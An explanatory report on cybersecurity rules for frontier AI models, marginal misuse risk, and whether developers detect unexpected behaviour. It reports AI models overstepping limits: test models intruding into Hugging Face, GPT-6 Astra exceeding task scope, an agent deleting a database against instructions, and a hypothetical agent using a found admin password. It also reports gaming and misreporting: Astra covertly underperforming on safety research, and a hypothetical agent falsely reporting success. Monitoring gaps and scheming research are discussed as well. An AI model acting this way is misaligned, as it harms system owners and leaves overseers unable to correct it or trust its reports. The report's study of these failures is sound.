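# Cybersecurity rules for advanced AI models, and whether developers can tell when a model behaves unexpectedly

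## What frontier models are and what counts as unexpected behaviour

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence models of its time. A few companies develop these models, and businesses, governments and individuals use them to write software, look for security flaws and operate computers, often with little supervision. Governments have begun to place security and reliability duties on the developers. A developer may have to protect its model from theft, test it before release, contain it during tests, monitor it in use, report incidents and let outsiders check its work. Most of these duties rely on the developer noticing when its model does something it should not. How reliably a developer can do this depends on what a model is and how it differs from the software that earlier security rules covered.

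### From model to agent

Frontier models are a kind of foundation model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, introduced the term for models that learn from broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Earlier AI systems mostly did one job, such as ranking search results, whereas a single foundation model can translate a letter, summarise a court file and repair a program. Many companies may build products on the same model, and a defect in it then reaches all of them.

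*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early regulatory proposal, suggested calling training data broad when it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks. That would include a crawl of the web but not a set of weather records. The proposal also warned that the idea might be too vague for a regulatory definition. California's legislature still used the word "broad" to define a foundation model, but under its act, which the AGORA archive reproduces as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a foundation model counts as a frontier model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

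A model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Input passes through layers of simple calculating units, and each weight sets the strength of a connection between units. In pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, images and other material through the model and adjusts the weights a little after each error. In post-training, the developer refines the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers. No engineer sets the weights by hand, and developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep them on their own servers and let customers send requests.

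Between the weights and any effect in the world stands more software. The harness gives the model its instructions, passes its output to tools such as a browser or a command line, and limits what those tools may do. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by using such tools. A deployment is one setting in which a model runs, with its own instructions, tools, safeguards and users. The company that trains the model is the developer and the organisation that puts it to use is the deployer, though one company can be both. (California's act uses "deploy" more narrowly, for making a frontier model available to a third party, so a developer's use of its own model inside the company is not deployment there.)

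*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. Each round starts from a state, which consists of the user's goal, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, the available tools and the current condition of the outside world. The harness, the software around the model, assembles the model's input from this state, and the model produces text in response. The harness reads that text as an action, such as a database query, carries it out and adds the result to the state for the next round. An odd sentence that a chatbot would only display may therefore be executed as a command when an agent produces it.

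### Why the same request can produce different outputs

A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T, the temperature, is a setting outside the model. The software then usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next moves, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

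| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and denies the request in about 2. The same weights and the same request produce both outcomes, so a denial doesn't mean that anything has broken. Lowering the temperature makes denials rarer but still possible. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next one, and each action changes what the agent encounters later, so one unlikely token early on can make the rest of the run quite different.

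A model's outputs may vary even when an operator switches off the random draw and always takes the most likely token. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them slightly affects the total, and a server that handles many requests together may change that order with the size of the batch. Willison (2025) quotes work from the company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified changes in server load, and hence batch size, as the main reason model services give varying answers. Variation also comes from outside the model, such as when a web page changes, a database gains a row, or the harness retrieves a different document.

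A developer can in principle replay a model's run exactly. To do so, it has to use the same weights, full input, settings, random-number generator state and numerical environment, and feed back the recorded result of every tool call. A developer that kept only the user's request and the final answer cannot recreate the run.

### Three security problems, and reliability

People use "AI model security" to refer to three different problems. The first is attacks on the model, such as a thief copying its weights or a saboteur tampering with its training. The second is people using the model for attacks, such as a criminal who has it write malicious software. The third is the model taking harmful actions that nobody told it to take. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models under test broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, an intrusion the company describes in *The Hugging Face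 incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The defences differ too. Secure servers and vetted staff protect the weights but do not stop a paying customer with bad intentions. Refusals and account checks may stop that customer, but they will not stop an agent that breaks into a system during a legitimate task. Such an agent needs a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems, and someone to monitor it. California's act has provisions for all three problems. In AGORA's text, critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to the weights that results in death or injury, and the definition of catastrophic risk covers both expert-level help with weapons and a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight.

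Security engineers plan for an opponent, while reliability engineers ask whether a system does its job under ordinary conditions, including ordinary faults. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and leaves deliberate attacks out of its measurements. It scores agents on consistency (whether a rerun gives the same result), robustness (whether the agent copes with a rephrased request or a failed tool), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its success) and safety (how bad its failures are).

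An agent's reliability can differ from its skill. One study measures how consistent an agent's outcomes are by averaging (2p − 1)² over a set of tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that always fails scores the maximum of 1, and an agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. Across 15 models, the study found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. It leaves safety out of the overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look excellent on average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes agents' failures as mostly benign and occasionally catastrophic, and recommends measuring the whole course of a task as well as its final result.

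Harmful actions that nobody requested are both a security problem and a reliability problem. Rabanser and colleagues include two such actions among their examples of reliability failures. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Neither case involved an attacker, but if a person had deleted a stranger's database, the owner would have called it an attack. Rules that cover only hostile outsiders would miss such events, as would rules based only on average performance.

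### What counts as unexpected

Unexpected behaviour is behaviour that departs from what the developer specified or intended, whether or not it does harm. The specification may consist of the developer's published rules for the model, the deployer's instructions, the user's request and the permissions on each tool. Even together, these leave a lot unspecified.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking tasks to see whether it would attack third parties outside the task. The Financial Express reported in *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* that Astra completed a simulated attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, and that it often recognised the limits of the task in its reasoning before going past them. The behaviour fell substantially when the testers told Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of scope.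 Some of it therefore depended on a gap in the wording, but the model's reasoning makes it hard to attribute all of it to misunderstanding.

OpenAI had meanwhile built its own test for the same fault, using difficult or impossible tasks. On its release page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company reports a rate of 0% for Astra, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol running without its production safeguards. Whether Astra stays within its scope can be judged only for a particular task and a particular statement of that scope.

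Giving a model written rules helps, but it does not prevent every failure. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with the safety laboratory Apollo Research to train two models to read and reason about a written specification before acting. Covert actions, meaning the deliberate withholding or distortion of relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other, though rare but serious failures remained.

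Developers also can't fix unexpected behaviour the way they fix an ordinary software defect. An engineer can usually repeat the steps that trigger a defect, trace it to a line of code, change the line and run the steps again, but a model's unexpected behaviour has no such line to find. For example, *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI first noticed on 20 August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on safety research without admitting it. One researcher's project stalled for days and resumed only after a switch to another model.

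To reproduce the effect, OpenAI's researchers had to build an experiment from pairs of coding tasks. The two versions of each task had identical technical content, but their names, comments and documentation differed so that one looked like safety research and the other like work on capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. A difference of that kind appears only over many runs.

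OpenAI found several possible causes, IT之家 reports. The gap had grown from almost nothing to six percentage points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards. In certain tests, one automated grader had given higher scores to quiet underperformance than to either open refusal or full effort. Subtracting the changes associated with one training dataset from the model's weights made the gap disappear, but further experiments did not show that the dataset alone could explain it. OpenAI could therefore measure the gap and even remove it, but did not confirm what caused it.

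### From record to report

Five things have to happen before a developer can be said to have known about unexpected behaviour and acted on it. As a hypothetical example, a wholesaler asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and gives it permission to read the accounts but not change them. One invoice doesn't balance. The agent finds an administrator's password in a shared folder, logs in with it, changes the supplier's record until the totals match, and reports that the job is complete.

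1. The behaviour is recorded. The harness has to keep the agent's commands along with its closing message. If it stores only the announcement, the login leaves no trace that leads back to the agent.
2. The behaviour is detected. Somebody, or a monitor (a program, often another model, that reads activity records and raises an alert), has to pick the login out of thousands of harmless entries. A monitor that misses few bad cases will often flag many harmless ones.
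3. Somebody recognises it for what it is. The alert reads "administrator login, 02:14", and an analyst who takes it for a colleague working late has seen the event without learning that an agent exceeded its permissions.
4. The finding reaches someone able to act. The wholesaler's analyst can change the password and restore the record. Only the developer can retrain the model or warn its other customers, and it may hear nothing.
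5. The developer reports the incident, an event that caused or could have caused harm, to an authority and to those affected. Each law defines the term more narrowly than that.

Good practice at the wholesaler would have made several of these steps easier. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes least privilege, traceable identity and auditability among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires, which would have kept the password out of this agent's reach. With a traceable identity, the agent's actions would have appeared under its own name instead of the administrator's.

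A developer can complete one step and still fail at the next. In Astra's case, OpenAI had records of the sessions, but its monitors did not flag the behaviour as misaligned; researchers noticed it in their own work. OpenAI reports, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, that in most of those sessions the chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers) contained no obvious decision to underperform. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, the failure came later in the sequence. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the significance of this was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident in July.

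Under a rule OpenAI has since adopted, a team is expected to pause an activity if it cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. An unexplained alert therefore now stops the work by default, but the rule has no effect on behaviour that never triggers an alert.

The law generally applies at the last step. California's act, in AGORA's text, gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. A developer that never recorded the event, or recorded it but mistook it for something else, can argue that the 15 days have not begun.

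## The dispute over how dangerous foundation models are in the wrong hands

People disagree about how much harm foundation models add when criminals or hostile states use them. This added harm, beyond what existing tools and public information already make possible, is called marginal risk. Criminals could already write fraudulent emails without a model, for example. Regulatory duties on developers cost money and can restrict access, so they are easier to justify if a model makes a real difference to an attacker.

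### The marginal-risk argument

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way of assessing marginal risk. They were concerned with open-weight models, but the method works for others too. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without the model.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
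4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the existing risk despite those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could not show on their own that open-weight models had increased the danger to society, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

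The method gave opposite results in the two cases that Kapoor and colleagues worked through themselves. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images. People had long made such images with photo-editing software, but open-weight models could be adapted to depict a particular person, ran on ordinary phones and laptops, and had already caused harm. They rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the models as well, and there was no known case of a malicious user succeeding with an open-weight model. The low rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

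The US telecommunications agency NTIA reached a similar view in its 2024 report on open-weight models, written under an executive order on AI. NTIA considered restricting the weights and simply accepting or promoting openness, but recommended monitoring the risks while preparing to act. Under this approach, the government would not restrict open weights "at this time", but would collect evidence, evaluate it and, if necessary, act on it, possibly by restricting access. Both documents are now mainly of historical interest, since they cover the models of 2024 and were written with the expectation that their conclusions would change.

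Any estimate of marginal risk also depends on what the model is compared with. An open-weight model may add little risk compared with a web search but a lot compared with a closed model, whose developer can monitor requests and cut off users. Comparing each new model only with the previous one can mislead, because each increase in risk may look small while the total becomes large.

California's act on frontier models sets a fixed baseline for judging the risk from information a model provides. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In AGORA's text of the act, the definition excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore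 rely on the exclusion if its model repeats a textbook passage on toxins, but not if its model gives dangerous instructions that are otherwise available only from a rival's model.

The exclusion does not cover actions. If a model breaks into a hospital's network, the damage counts even if the model used only techniques from public manuals. However, the act's provision on cyberattacks applies only to attacks without meaningful human oversight, so it does not cover an attack that a criminal closely directs, however damaging.

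### What attackers have gained so far

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes accounts of misuse it finds on its own service. The cases in Anthropic (2025) included a romance-scam bot, a store for stolen payment cards and the use of stolen data to profile victims, all existing types of crime that AI made less labour-intensive.

The more recent cases are more serious. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a political hacker with stolen access keys, several individuals seeking money and a state espionage operator. Each kept up a campaign against multiple victims that Anthropic judges would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Investigators can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack came from a well-resourced group.

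In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the high-risk attackers differed from the low-risk ones in orchestration, or how well they combined agents and tools into a whole operation, and no longer in technical skill.

This is good evidence that attackers find models useful, but it comes from one company and covers only the misuse it detected. It also has no comparison group of similar attackers without a model. The September cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the more capable Fable and Mythos classes appeared only in one case of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. This may be because the restrictions on those models worked or because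 attackers could already do what they wanted with weaker ones.

Attacks with a free tool, ARTEX, point towards the second explanation. ARTEX is a harness that runs several agents to find and exploit weaknesses in a network. Its creator published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing. It contains no model, so users connect one of their choice. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) describes an FBI notice issued on 13 November. Some attackers had gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In South Korea, they took personal data on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The FBI also found that ARTEX let people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks.

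The attackers mostly chose cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI said they did so because the models balanced ability with cost and lacked visible safeguards when users presented their work as security testing. The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to a Chinese group that breached about 140 targets in 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026).

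On 5 December the FBI publicly warned of AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement, which it had observed since at least October. The attackers used AI at various stages with limited human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that US officials increasingly suspect hackers affiliated with China of using ARTEX against government systems. US agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China rejects the allegation.

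The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw the same increase but found little new in the methods. Its head, Richard Horne, expects a possibly unprecedented rise in incidents. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, he attributes the rise to long-tolerated weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale. In its guidance of 24 November, the agency found that tools like ARTEX mostly exploit leaked or default passwords, badly configured systems and weak interfaces between programs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

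The NCSC had earlier forecast that the most significant development up to 2027 would come from AI that helps attackers find and exploit flaws in code and configuration, but many of the attackers in late 2026 did not need anything that advanced.

Some people take the lack of new methods as evidence that models add little risk. This doesn't follow, because marginal risk includes additional harm by familiar methods. The expected harm from a type of attack is roughly

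number of attempts × probability of success × average damage.

Suppose a criminal working by hand tries to break into ten companies a month and succeeds at one. With AI agents, the same criminal tries a thousand and breaks into a hundred. The method, the success rate and the damage to each victim are the same, but there are 99 more victims a month. Evidence from 2026 suggests models have increased the number of attempts and reduced the skill and time each attempt needs. Nobody has measured how many of the attacks would have happened anyway.

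The ARTEX attacks also count against one assumption behind the low 2024 rating, because defenders had access to good tools but many had not invested in using them. The FBI found ARTEX especially effective against neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. Changing a default password is easy and needs no rule for AI developers, which supports those who would rather put duties on the operators of vulnerable systems.

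### What Claude Mythos Preview adds

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, and offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Sceptics suspected the company was exaggerating the model's abilities.

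Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an independent research group, distinguishes the ability to find a flaw in software from the ability to develop an exploit. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw to crash a program or take it over. An attacker needs both abilities to break in through a new flaw.

There is clear evidence that Mythos Preview is better at developing exploits than the earlier trend predicted. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The sceptics who concluded that the two models were equal relied on results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview or on tests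 where both models scored close to the maximum.

It is harder to say how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security company AISLE reports that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

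The maintainers of curl, a widely audited code library, had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and gave four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the main gain was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

The UK's AI Security Institute also ran Mythos Preview on simulated networks, where an agent has to complete a whole chain of attack steps. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on these tasks. Epoch AI notes that the model completed one of the simulations in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

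Mythos Preview therefore adds a different risk from the ARTEX attacks. An organisation can stop the simplest attacks with good passwords and careful configuration but still have unpatched software flaws. Better exploit development reduces the time it has to patch them. Epoch AI expects that if such abilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

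### Biological weapons

The evidence on biological misuse is thinner. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that compared access to a language model with access to the internet alone. Neither found that the model made it significantly easier to get the information needed for a biological attack. Information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work.

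Those studies used models that are now more than two years old. By June 2025 a working group set up by California's governor had concluded that there was growing evidence of models helping novices towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office supporting the California bill, quotes the group's report, which cites AI companies' own findings of "concerning capability jumps". Anthropic's September 2026 report also has a section on biological misuse.

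Past incidents are a poor guide to the risk of biological attacks because such attacks are rare. Governments can watch thousands of attempted cyberattacks and adjust the rules, but a single biological attack could kill a great many people, so a government that waits for proof of harm may wait too long. Supporters of safety duties that apply before a model's release rely heavily on this argument.

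### The case for and against open weights

Open weights sharpen the dispute because their release is irreversible. A developer that publishes a model can't recall the copies, see how people use them or stop users from training its safeguards away. According to the NCSC, Russian hackers have adapted and retrained open models for their own intelligence needs.

Openness also has benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records to the developer. Researchers can study the model's inner workings, and smaller companies can build products without depending on a few suppliers. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a July 2026 letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies. Nearly half of the founders in a survey it mentions used open-weight models in their products. Nvidia, Microsoft,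 Dell and other large companies made a similar case in their own letter.

Most of the large companies behind that letter have business interests in open models, as The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out. Their opponents Anthropic and OpenAI also have a business interest, since cheaper Chinese models put pressure on their prices. Both are reportedly lobbying in private for restrictions on those models, although OpenAI later signed the letter.

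Keeping the weights closed reduces misuse but does not prevent it. ARTEX can also connect to Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Amazon found attackers stealing the keys that customers use to reach hosted models, then using the stolen keys to pay for the search for more keys. Such requests appear to the developer to come from a legitimate customer. Companies also search their own software for flaws, so even a developer that reads every request may be unable to tell an attacker from a defender.

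Safeguards on closed models can also obstruct defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's models, it first tried hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems.

Restricting the strongest closed models may only delay attackers' access to similar capabilities. In May 2026, US government evaluators placed the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July they judged another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, comparable to a US model from about six months earlier, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. If that gap held for hacking, open models would match Mythos Preview around the end of 2026. It will probably take longer, since The Decoder reports that even the newer Kimi K3 was far behind leading Western models on cybersecurity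 tests in July. Defenders can use the delay to fix flaws, which Project Glasswing was meant to help them do.

### Which duties follow

Supporters of rules on models want developers to deal with danger before it reaches users. A single model may serve millions of people, and only its developer can test it before anyone else has access. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) calls for urgent government action on models with strong hacking abilities. The Future of Life Institute goes further and proposes a federal authority and strict liability for the most advanced systems. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. The institute argues that care alone cannot remove the risks of these systems because nobody can anticipate them all.

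Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government safety reviews for both open and closed models. The White House has instead chosen a voluntary testing programme and exempted open-weight models from it, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, argues that regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would also do little about attackers who prefer cheap ones, as in the ARTEX attacks.

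Supporters of rules on use would punish the attack rather than regulate the model. The Atlantic Council takes this view because it holds that the law should treat different technologies even-handedly and that regulators should focus on conduct. A June 2026 House draft would bar states from regulating the development of models for three years but let them go on regulating use, according to ClearanceJobs' *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Would Reshape AI Regulation* (2026). Rules on use avoid burdening the many people who use models lawfully, but they work less well against a hacker in a country that will not prosecute, and they usually take effect after the damage is done.

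The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants new law to address risks that have already caused harm. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argue in *EFF to Lawmakers* that established practices such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented or reduced the Hugging Face incident. McKinney and Python (2026) add in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that developers discovered most such incidents long after they occurred. This approach has the firmest evidence behind it and its remedies are well understood, but it is less useful against a rare catastrophe that has not happened yet.

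Some of the duties below appear in the proposals themselves, while others follow from their reasoning.

| Position | Duties on developers | Duties on others |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on models | Protect the weights, test for dangerous abilities before release, report incidents, let outsiders check | Governments set thresholds and build the expertise to review models |
| Rules on uses | Few before release; help investigators after misuse | Deployers limit what their agents can do; prosecutors pursue attackers |
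| Defence of open weights | Test before release and publish the results; no duty to monitor copies that others run | Hosting companies watch for abuse; organisations fix their own weaknesses |
| Demonstrated risks first | Contain hazardous tests and monitor them closely | Deployers take the same precautions with hazardous tasks |

Developers can test open-weight models before release, but they have to do more than developers of closed models. The developer of a closed model can test it with its safeguards in place, watch how customers use it and tighten the safeguards later. An open-weight developer cannot correct copies of the model after release, so it has to test what the model can do once users have removed the safeguards.

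## The laws that apply to frontier developers and those proposed

The European Union and three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed binding rules for frontier developers. The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements and existing powers, while Congress, Australia and California are considering stricter laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish a safety framework, a written plan for managing the most serious risks from their models. The laws differ on whether the plan must also be adequate.

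### Publishing a plan and meeting a standard

Laws can require a developer to tell the government or the public what it does about security (a disclosure duty) or to reach a certain level of security (a performance duty).

Suppose one developer announces that nobody on its staff can copy the model's weights without a colleague's approval, and a rival announces that any engineer can copy them because it considers theft unlikely. If both announcements are true, both companies have met a disclosure duty. If the law required two-person approval, the rival would be breaking it even though its announcement was true.

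California's SB 53 requires slightly more than disclosure. In AGORA's text, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. A developer that quietly drops an approval rule in its framework therefore breaks the law, but one whose framework never included the rule does not break the law by operating without it.

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The act sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

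### The laws already passed

| Law | Models covered | Status in December 2026 | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Duties in force since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | European Commission; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
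| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 | Attorney general, with a new oversight office; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | More than 10²⁶ | Signed in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | Annual independent audits of large developers |

All four laws use the computing power spent on training to decide which models they cover. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, engineers estimate the number of operations in pre-training as

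C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's rules would cover it and the American ones would not. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so another 5 × 10²⁵ operations in post-training would bring the same model under its act.

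Only a handful of models exceeded the American threshold when Illinois passed its law, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections that about 30 will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The state laws apply to developers based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models.

A developer can calculate how much computing power it will use before training begins, so it can predict whether a model will meet the threshold. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes how a broad definition burdens relatively harmless models, while a narrow one may miss models that matter. California's Department of Technology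 must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

**The European Union.** The EU's rules are the closest of the four to a performance duty. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Models above a lower threshold of 10²³ are subject only to transparency and copyright duties. The AI Act gives little detail on how to comply, so the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025. Regulators presume that a developer who follows the Code complies with the Act, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

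Under the Code, a developer always assesses four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer sets its own measurable limits in advance and releases the model only if every risk is within them. Two companies could therefore reach different decisions about equally dangerous models, but setting the limits in advance makes them harder to relax when a release date approaches.

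The Code requires developers to publish less than California does. They must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when a model may pose more risk than others already on the market, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET considers this a significant limit on public scrutiny.

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since August 2026, it has been able to have a model restricted or withdrawn and to fine its developer, under Articles 93 and 101 of the Act. The maximum fine for a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

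**California.** The maximum penalty in California is far lower, at $1 million per violation. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue line, that is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue, and can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

Frontier developers with lower revenue must still publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. However, the act sets no fine for those that ignore these duties, because its civil penalties apply only to large developers.

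**New York.** The bill New York's legislature first passed contained a performance duty that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's. Her office announced the penalties shown in the table.

In the summary *United States*, Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, gives January 2027 as the starting date. The new oversight office will be part of New York's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that the state could use an existing platform for financial regulators to pass confidential safety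 reports to other states.

**Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026. It follows California's model and is the first state law to require annual audits by an independent third party. OpenAI endorsed it, but both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken part in the negotiations, so the companies' support is weak evidence that the rules are demanding. Because of their involvement, the journalist Rebecca Kern expects less industry resistance to federal rules modelled on these state laws.

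### What the US federal government can do now

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Mondaq, *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI*, 2026). The order asks developers to give the government early access to their models (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Federal agencies can then assess the models' risks to national security. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing before release (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026).

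The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers. The order sets no computing threshold, so the director can consider abilities that a count of operations would miss, but a developer has no formula for predicting whether the programme will cover its next model.

In September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee with overall oversight. Among other things, the controls should keep models from unintentionally breaking into other systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

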